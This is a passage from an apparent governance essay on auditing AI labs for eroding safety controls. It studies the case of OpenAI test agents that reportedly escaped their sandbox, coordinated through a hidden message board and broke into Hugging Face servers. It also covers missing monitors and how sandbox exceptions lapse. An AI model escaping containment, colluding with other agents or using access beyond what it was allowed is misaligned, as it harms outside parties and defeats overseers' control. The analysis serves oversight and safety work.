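OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower, with four assessors, each with its own subject. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat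 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a company's newest and least tested models are often internal. But the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group above OpenAI's managers will see them.

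Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's promise. An auditor should therefore compare any later programme with that promise as well as with the November terms. Transluce and OpenAI do plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step towards what Altman promised.

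Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord had no deadlines. In early December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

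As of December 6, nothing required the auditors to finish by a particular date, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | White House audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors see | Internal tools, non-public data and private reports | Selected models, records and tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Not in the published deadlines |
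| Who may redact | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI, but Apollo Research and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions | Not in the published deadlines |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no payment, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | Presumably each company, since it hires the auditor |
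| How often they return | Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Pilots of six weeks (Transluce) and four months (Apollo Research) | No date for finishing or returning |

Regular visits matter because erosion is a change over time, which a single visit cannot show. METR's past evaluations have mostly followed model releases, at irregular intervals. In the list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 17 months separate the evaluations of Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, though METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in between. METR tried a better schedule with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers the participating companies as a whole, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone has released a model.

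Most of this work assesses how dangerous the models are, rather than whether people follow the rules. An assessor can conclude that today's risk is low at a company where half the exceptions to the rules have no approval. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. This is a fair objection to auditing a claim such as "our model will not try to escape human control". It is a weaker objection to auditing a rule such as "two people must approve access to the model's weights", which an auditor could test this month with a sample of 59 access records.

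### When the auditors drift

Auditors' standards can slip too. An auditor who has accepted a weak justification three years in a row will find it hard to reject in the fourth, because that would mean admitting that the earlier reports were wrong. Working alongside the people under audit adds to the pressure to accept it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors have a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes a habit of deferring to the banks, and one employee told him they saw "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

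Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

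METR's published work suggests that these ties have not silenced it. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised its use of a staff survey. In November it questioned whether Anthropic had been right about its own threshold. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It may have agreed because the risk was low, or because its ties make it easier to criticise Anthropic's reasoning than its conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell which while the key evidence is redacted. Gyges's strongest point is about access, because METR could not do this work without the companies' permission, even though it takes no money from them.

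The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

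The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. It is still a warning about the White House commitments, under which each AI company will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. Companies could instead pay into a shared fund that assigns auditors by lot, but the field is far from doing this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially, so the terms of the partnership deserve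 scrutiny.

Rotating auditors is the usual way to keep them from becoming too familiar with what they audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and when the factory's owner paid for the audit. But less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer, so replacing a veteran with a beginner might cancel out the benefit of rotation.

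Financial auditing has the same problem. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and found no sign that it became more likely after many years. New auditors do not yet know where to look. US law requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay, so that the files and some of the knowledge remain.

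AI companies could copy this more easily than they could rotate whole organisations, because so few organisations are qualified. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator could replace a third of its team at a company each year. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make staff wait before moving from the auditor to the company.

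A more direct check is for a second organisation to repeat part of the audit. It could examine, from the beginning, 59 randomly chosen cases that the first auditor had passed. If it found no faults, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the cases the first auditor passed were faulty. The second organisation would need the same unredacted evidence, so Anthropic's refusal to show METR's full report to a parliamentary committee is a practical obstacle. A company unwilling to share confidential evidence with politicians might share it with a government technical body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models.

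### What only the staff can report

In January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was still in orbit, NASA managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of its damaged wing. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling this "bordering on irresponsible". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that he showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. An audit of NASA's records that week would have found no objection from him.

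Fraud investigators depend heavily on people like Rocha. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a study of 1,921 cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that 43% were uncovered by a tip, usually from an employee, 14% by internal audits and 3% by external audits. The study covers only detected frauds. Erosion also differs from fraud in that it can happen without anyone hiding anything. Tips may therefore be less common, since staff who have come to see a departure from the rules as normal have no reason to report it. New employees, who still remember the written rule from their training, may be the best source of tips.

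Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. It released an update to staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is a good idea especially for detecting erosion, because someone who notices a fourth renewal is more likely to wonder whether it breaks the rules than to be ready to report a violation.

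California's SB 53 also requires large developers to give some employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter. But the protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor or an ordinary software developer who noticed that a whole team had switched off its permission prompts might not qualify. Before relying on a company's channel, an auditor should check who may use it and what its policy excludes.

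A lack of reports, like a clean safety record, is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An auditor can survey staff anonymously to check whether they are seeing problems and not reporting them. If 30 out of 200 people say they saw somebody bypass a control in the past year and the reporting channel received 2 reports, most of what staff know is not reaching anyone who could act on it. The auditor can also send a harmless test report through the channel and time the response.

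Outside assessors can hear from staff too, but publishing what they hear is harder. Under Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a good argument for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and anyone who receives a tip should check the system's actual state before treating the tip as a finding. But some of the most useful things an employee could report, such as reviewers no longer reading what they approve, are very hard to prove from documents.

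## A case examined: the warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, includes dates for much of what staff noticed and did beforehand, so we can check whether the measures described so far would have given a warning in time.

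The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but agents running on an internal-only research model did most of the damage. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the public internet.

### What staff saw and what they did

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the main breach |
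|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents messaging one another and reaching the internet without permission | Not in OpenAI's report | About 46 |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | 14 |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | 6 |
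| July 7 | No new warning | Resumed the cybersecurity tests | 4 |

By July 8, agents were on the internet again. The main breach lasted from July 11 to July 13, and agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

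OpenAI discovered its role in the breach while investigating a separate alert. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's systems, where agents were still at work. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21.

OpenAI's report leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know about the earlier warnings. It does not identify the team that noticed the problem in late May or the people that team told. It gives no reason for the advice on June 27 and does not name the person who approved the restart on July 7.

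The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on July 5 and 6 that the board existed or why it mattered. This failure of information to reach leaders closely resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

### The safeguards OpenAI left off

OpenAI protects its public products with filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions that tell agents to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. It used none of these in the ExploitGym runs. It also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which automatically check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

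OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters, since nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter stops it from hacking. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not interfere with a test. OpenAI attributes the gap in monitoring to its focus on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported.

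OpenAI has not said who decided to run the tests this way. Its report mentions no formal exception, no approver, no end date and no safeguard to compensate for the missing monitoring. OpenAI may have internal records of these, which a technical report would not necessarily include.

In practice, the sandbox was the compensating control for the missing filters, though OpenAI does not describe it that way. If somebody had written down that running without filters was acceptable only because the sandbox contained the agents, the late-May observation that they were getting out would have required somebody to approve the arrangement again or end it.

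Some evidence suggests that executives knew about the monitoring gap. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed executives months before the incident to warn that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no further security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

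If the account is accurate, those executives granted an exception by sending that reply. They knew a safeguard was missing and chose to go ahead, but nobody set a date to reconsider the decision.

### Which measures would have given a signal

A log of failures grouped by control would probably have worked best. OpenAI could have required that a second failure of any control within three months go to a senior person with the power to stop the work. Under that rule, the late-May observation would have counted as the first failure of the sandbox and the June 27 alert as the second, so the case would have reached that person two weeks before the breach. If the team had not logged what it saw in May, the July 5 failure would have been the second, and the case would have reached that person six days before the breach.

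The rule depends on staff filing these events under the same heading. In May, agents in training runs reached the internet, and in June, agents in a test moved around OpenAI's internal network. Staff would have matched the two if the log had a single heading for "keeping agents isolated", but might not have if it had separate headings for internet access and internal traffic.

Monitoring the override rate would not have revealed the decision on June 27. If on-call staff normally let activity continue after 8 of every 200 alerts, this decision would have raised the count to 9. Reviewing a random tenth of overrides would have had only a 10% chance of including it. A better rule would be to review every case in which responders confirm that an agent did something prohibited and then let it continue. There should be few such cases. A weekly review would have reached this one by July 4, while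 a quarterly review could easily have come too late.

A search for unrecorded exceptions could have found the missing monitoring at any time by listing all running jobs and checking which had a monitor attached. But the missing monitoring would have counted as a departure only if the baseline required monitoring for tests. OpenAI's practice apparently did not, so a scan against its own rules might have found full compliance. Even with a stricter baseline, ExploitGym would have been one entry in a list of unmonitored jobs. Somebody would have had to rank that list to put a test of hacking ability near the top, where it should have been.

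Two other measures would have missed the problem. Renewal rates can be calculated only when exceptions are recorded with end dates, and comparing versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have helped because its text did not change during these weeks. A yearly audit at a random time would have had about a one in eight chance of falling within the 46 days between the first warning and the breach.

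Planted tests might even have been reassuring, because the responders on June 27 noticed the suspicious activity and traced it to its source, so they would probably have scored well at spotting trouble. Their mistake came afterwards, when they decided how to respond. To test that decision, a company would need a drill in which responders have to choose whether to stop a valuable run.

### How much hindsight helps

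These warnings stand out partly because OpenAI went back and looked for them. Its report does not state how many other alerts the on-call staff handled in June, or how often agents broke minor rules without doing harm. Willison (2026) wrote that he could see how a company might fail to notice a tiny share of its training agents leaving one another messages. If the rule about repeated failures had flagged 50 controls a month, a busy executive might have let this one pass too.

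OpenAI could test how clear the warning was by giving reviewers every alert from June, without telling them what happened next, and asking which ones they would have escalated. The warning was fairly clear if they picked out the June 27 alert and four others, but not if they picked out 200.

OpenAI's estimate of what it could have caught needs similar caution. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But in the same post it says that it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident will do well on that incident. A page would also have led only to another human decision, and on June 27 people decided to continue.

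It is harder to excuse what happened after July 5 by saying that the warnings were clear only in hindsight. By then responders had found evidence of an administrator-level compromise, and tests of the same kind resumed two days later.

### Three explanations, tested against the dates

Some people think OpenAI understood the warnings and tolerated them. Others think it underestimated its models, or that it handled an ordinary security incident badly. Each explanation fits some of the dates better than it fits others.

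The explanation that OpenAI underestimated its models is most plausible for the period before late May, when it set up the tests. Other companies seem to have made the same mistake. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). However, Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, argued the day after OpenAI's admission that expert assessments and existing benchmarks had already suggested models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI was also running ExploitGym to find out how capable its models were, so the test's safety should not have depended on guessing the result.

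The explanation that OpenAI's staff underestimated the agents gets weaker with each later date. By June 27 responders had seen agents moving through the network, and by July 5 they had evidence of a serious compromise. Staff could have kept underestimating the agents after that only if they missed the connection between these events.

They may well have missed it, so a failure of incident response best describes the period from June 27 to July 7. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view, and OpenAI agrees that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed. In its technical report, the company concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its blog post on the same day used the stronger "should have".

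The restart makes more sense on this reading. Responders closed the security holes they had found and reported a flaw in the software to its maker, as they would after an ordinary break-in. Those steps are enough if the holes are the problem, but not if hundreds of persistent agents will go looking for another one. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

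Poor incident response does not explain why the monitoring was missing, or why executives apparently left it out after a warning. Critics such as Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blame greed. The emails are the best evidence for that view, and the June 27 decision also fits it. But the leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident apparently did not know about the message board, and responders took the compromised service offline the same day. Pressure to release models on time also explains hurried tests of GPT-5.6 Sol better than it explains tests of the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

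The most plausible account combines all three. OpenAI misjudged the risk and left the monitoring off, executives accepted that gap when employees pointed it out, and poor communication wasted the warnings that followed. The claim about the executives is the least certain because it depends on a single news report.

It is still unclear whether this was erosion. Showing that it was would require evidence that OpenAI had once been stricter, for example by monitoring similar tests or stopping earlier runs over smaller problems. OpenAI has published nothing about its earlier practice that would settle the question.

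### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test, which would include the ExploitGym runs. For Astra, the more advanced model that OpenAI was then preparing, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

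OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs. That figure applies only to the inference (running a model, as opposed to updating it) that OpenAI monitors, and the company has not disclosed how much that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored half of its inference, its total inference cost would rise by about 10%. That expense gives managers a lasting reason to exempt some runs, so the share of runs with monitoring is worth including in the baseline.

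OpenAI also changed how staff should respond to the most severe alerts. They should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff looked for a reason to stop the test and did not find one. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because they had confirmed that the activity was real and could not have dismissed the alert as false.

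On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Pausing them within half an hour of the alert would probably have kept the agents from reading the secrets.

However, the 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts from the new monitors, and in August OpenAI was still deciding which behaviour would count as severe. The rule might not cover an alert like the one on June 27, which came from a network security tool. OpenAI is also writing down who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July. It wants to add a system that shuts down a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

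### What outsiders have checked

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

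The investigation covered the agents, not the people overseeing them. It excluded the events during training in May and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Most of what the public knows about the late-May observation, the advice on June 27 and the restart therefore comes from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Before publishing its findings, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, The Decoder reported.

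Governments may be able to get more information. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, which could include the on-call records from June 27. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty may not cover a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. According to Fortune (2026), US congressman Pat Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of similar cases.

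In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing the researchers for being outspoken about safety and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Even if OpenAI is right about the reason, the fear would still matter, because the earliest warning in this case came from staff who happened to notice something odd.

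## Deciding whether a change is erosion and what to do about it

Logs, tests and audits can only flag a change, and somebody then has to judge it. People can judge badly even after a good warning, as OpenAI's responders did when they traced an alert to its source and advised letting the test continue.

Suppose an AI company requires an automated monitor to check every action its agents take during internal tests. When one team tests a new model on timed coding tasks, the checks slow the agent so much that it runs out of time. The head of testing switches the monitor off for 14 days, on condition that the agent works in a sandbox without internet access. The test overruns, so the head of testing renews the exception on days 14, 28 and 42. After the third renewal, the company's register flags the case, and a reviewer from outside the team takes it up.

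### Five questions about a flagged change

The reviewer first asks whether new evidence about the risk prompted the change, or only cost and deadlines. Cost can be a fair reason, since every control takes money or time, but it isn't evidence that the change is safe. The head of testing had a technical reason for the first 14 days, because the delay was spoiling the results. The only reasons given for the three renewals were the unfinished test and the release date. The team could have fixed the monitor with another month, so the deadline was the real reason for renewing.

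The team also points out that nothing has gone wrong in six weeks, but with the monitor off, hardly anyone was checking for problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for making its engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger instead of requiring proof that it was safe. The reviewer should likewise ask the team for evidence that the change is safe.

The next question is who gains from the change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should also oversee it. Here the head of testing had to deliver results by the release date and approved all four periods. Nobody without a stake in the test has looked at those decisions, though they may still be right.

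The reviewer then tests the compensating control by opening a session in the sandbox and trying to reach an outside address. The connection succeeds. In week five, an engineer had connected the sandbox to a download server so that the agent could install software, and that server passes requests on to the internet. Nobody noticed that this made the condition false, though it had been true when the head of testing first wrote it down.

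A condition has to be specific before anyone can test it. The FAA's *AC 120-125* (2023), the US aviation regulator's guidance on flying with broken equipment, rules out conditions such as "if alternate procedures are established and used" and requires the airline to spell out the procedure.

Reversing a change means both restoring the control and undoing any harm. The team can switch the monitor back on in minutes, though it would have to restart two days of work. But nobody can take back a password that an agent has sent to an outside server. The team saved a record of every action, so the monitor can still check the past six weeks. Reversibility determines how fast the reviewer should act, but it doesn't help much in telling erosion from adaptation.

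Reversing a change is often harder in practice than on paper. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) warns that when agents grant people extra access during an emergency, urgency, ambiguity and social pressure can make harmful exceptions seem normal. A theoretical model in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) predicts that organisations will only partly undo changes made in a temporary crisis, especially where the systems involved are already widespread. A reviewer who orders a control restored should therefore compare the result with the baseline.

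Finally, the reviewer adds up the changes. Each approval covered 14 days, but together they cover 56. Two other teams have exceptions to the same monitor, so 3 of the company's 12 current tests are running without it, while the baseline allows none. The Columbia board found that nobody in the shuttle program's management was responsible for assessing the risks of its separate systems together. The FAA guidance similarly warns airlines that one broken component can affect whether it is safe to fly with a second.

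The reviewer concludes that the first 14 days were an ordinary exception, though somebody else should have approved it, and that the renewals were erosion. The company pauses the test until the monitor is running again, closes the route through the download server, and runs the monitor over the saved records. The other two teams have to test their sandboxes that day.

The team could have made a good case for changing the rule instead. Suppose it sets the monitor to read each action just after the agent takes it, so that monitoring doesn't slow the agent down. The team plants 100 dangerous actions, and the delayed monitor flags as many as the original did, though too late to stop the fastest ones. The head of security weighs that loss against a sandbox tested the same week, approves the delayed monitor for timed tests only, and publishes the reasons. This would be adaptation because the company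 would know what protection it was giving up.

A reviewer should judge the five answers separately instead of combining them into a score. A failed compensating control is enough to end an exception, however good the other answers are, whereas an approver's stake in the outcome is only a reason to get a second opinion. If the records are inconclusive and the possible harm is irreversible, it is safer to restore the control before debating the change.

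### Automatic expiry

Some organisations already make exceptions expire. Under the Indiana Office of Technology's *Exceptions Management Policy*, an exception to the state's IT rules lasts only six months and cannot renew automatically. An agency that still doesn't comply has to submit a new request with an updated plan. Kean University's *Exception Management Policy* allows 12 months and requires a new risk analysis for each renewal.

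Automatic expiry helps because a neglected exception ends instead of continuing. This works best for controls that software can restore, such as a monitor that switches back on after 14 days. It works less well for the unpatched payroll server, which can't be patched automatically when its exception expires on day 90. Expiry can only force someone to choose between renewing the exception and taking the server out of service.

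An exception can also be set to end when a particular event happens. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, proposes that every governance document should state which events and what time limit require it to be revalidated, and who is responsible for starting the revalidation. The exception for the monitor could have ended "after 14 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model, its tools or the sandbox's network access". Connecting the download server would then have ended it in week five. The controls themselves should not lapse this way.

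### A higher signature for each renewal

Airlines follow a stricter version of this system. When a plane has a broken part that it can safely fly without for a while, the airline must repair it within a fixed time, which is 3 days for one category of parts and 10 days for another. In these categories, the airline can approve one extension itself and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Only the FAA can approve further extensions, and no extension can be longer than the original period. If an airline abuses its right to approve extensions, the FAA can withdraw it.

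In the monitoring case, the head of testing could have granted the first 14 days, but the first renewal would have needed approval from the head of security and the second from an executive. Each renewal would have gone to someone who had not defended the earlier decisions. The required approver can also depend on the risk. The University of Nebraska (2022) requires more senior signatures for riskier exceptions and bars leaders from approving their own requests. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a waiver normally needs the consent of the organisations that agreed to the requirement, and the next level up must be told about the request.

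Senior approvers can get approval fatigue too. In the earlier example, a company grants 10 new exceptions a month and renews 80% of those that reach an end date. Its overseers eventually approve 40 renewals a month, 32 of them for exceptions that have already been renewed at least once. An executive who had to sign all 32 would soon be skimming. At a 50% renewal rate, there would be only 5. Escalation therefore works best when lower-level overseers already refuse many requests.

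### Capping exceptions with a budget

A cap on open exceptions forces people to compare them. Once the cap is reached, a team that wants a new exception has to persuade the company to close another.

Software reliability engineers use a similar device called an error budget. They set a target for how often a service must work, and the budget is the amount of failure the target allows. If the target is 99.9% and the service gets 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. Under the policy in *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that exceeds its budget stops releasing changes, except for urgent and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review of the cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

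The company in the monitoring case could set a budget for unmonitored testing. Suppose its agents run for 10,000 hours in tests every four weeks, and it allows 2% of that, or 200 hours, without the monitor. The timed test runs 10 hours a day, so the first 14 days use 140 hours, or 70% of the budget, which would trigger an immediate review. The first renewal would bring the total to 280 hours, so the company would have to refuse it.

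The company should measure this over the latest four weeks, not by calendar month. If the exception began mid-month, about 140 hours would fall in each of two months, and neither would exceed 200. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) recommends a rolling period for a similar reason, because with fixed months the length of a freeze depends on the date of the outage.

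They also describe a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze. Each use counts as a failure and requires a review. A safety team could copy this for emergencies, since people may ignore a cap that allows no exceptions. Hilton and colleagues found that freezes can also cause problems. If developers keep building during a freeze, the changes pile up and cause a burst of failures when releases resume.

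The comparison with software errors is imperfect. Failed web requests are much alike, but a single unmonitored test of hacking ability could be more dangerous than a hundred late patches, so some controls should have a budget of zero. Servers also record their own errors, while a budget for exceptions counts only those that somebody found or reported. Finally, having a budget encourages people to use it up. A team with 60 unmonitored hours left may see no reason to leave them unused, which would make some loss of protection routine.

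### Independent approval, restoration and open amendment

Separating the approver from the beneficiary deals with the conflict of interest directly, but the approver also needs an independent budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program paid for the safety staff who oversaw it, so they depended on the program for their livelihoods. Independence can also make approvers too cautious, because someone who is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for finished work has an incentive to refuse. Teams should therefore be able to appeal, and the company should record what is lost when requests are refused.

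Restoring the control is the best response when it worked before and the potential harm is severe. Doing so also lets the company find out whether it still needs the exception. But it may stop work, which isn't worthwhile if the control mostly produced false alarms.

In that case it is better to amend the rule openly, much as Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's revised framework to a promise they doubted the company would keep. When everyone breaks a rule, staff also learn that rules are optional. But amending a rule can reward a team for ignoring it long enough, so anyone proposing an amendment should have to estimate how much protection has been lost since the baseline, including through exceptions already granted.

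### Triggers and false alarms

A company should choose its triggers before it needs them, because a manager facing a deadline will find reasons why the current case is different. The values in this table are examples, and each company would have to adjust them to its own risks and records.

| Trigger | Example value | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals of one exception | Second request | Approval one level higher |
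| Total age of one exception | 6 months | Restore the control or propose an amendment |
| Unmonitored testing | More than 2% of hours in the latest four weeks | No new exceptions, except emergencies |
| Exceptions to the same control | 5 teams in three months | Review the rule |
| Planted tests missed | 10 of 29 | Run a second batch, then reduce reviewers' workload |
| Compensating control fails a test | Once | End the exception the same day |

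Even good triggers will produce many false alarms. If each of these six independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, the company would have at least one in about 26% of months and almost certainly within a year.

Most flagged changes may also turn out to be justified. Suppose a company makes 200 changes to its controls in a year, of which 10 are erosion. If its triggers flag 8 of those 10 and 10% of the other 190, reviewers will get 27 cases, and 19 of them (70%) will be justified. The usual response to a trigger should therefore be brief, such as an hour spent on the five questions. Only a failed safeguard or a serious danger justifies stopping work at once.

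False alarms do more damage when people feel accused. If managers punish teams for having exceptions, teams will stop recording them. The register might shrink from 60 entries to 20 while the same 60 machines still run without the control. Thurgood's policy states that a freeze is not a punishment. The FAA's approach is also sensible, because an airline can lose its privilege for abusing extensions but not for reporting a broken part.

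A company can apply the same principle by penalising only concealed exceptions, never honest requests. When it first scans for unrecorded exceptions, it could give teams two weeks to register them without consequences. Asking for an exception also has to be easier than hiding one. If approval takes a week and switching off the monitor takes a minute, many people will switch it off. An on-call approver could immediately grant a 24-hour exception, which the system would record and end automatically.

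Some teams will learn to stay just below the triggers. For example, a team might close every exception a day before it reaches six months. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* argues that making decisions easier to review can also make the approval process easier for insiders to learn. Reviewing a few randomly chosen exceptions, whatever their age, makes the triggers harder to exploit.

### Replacing tired reviewers with an automated check

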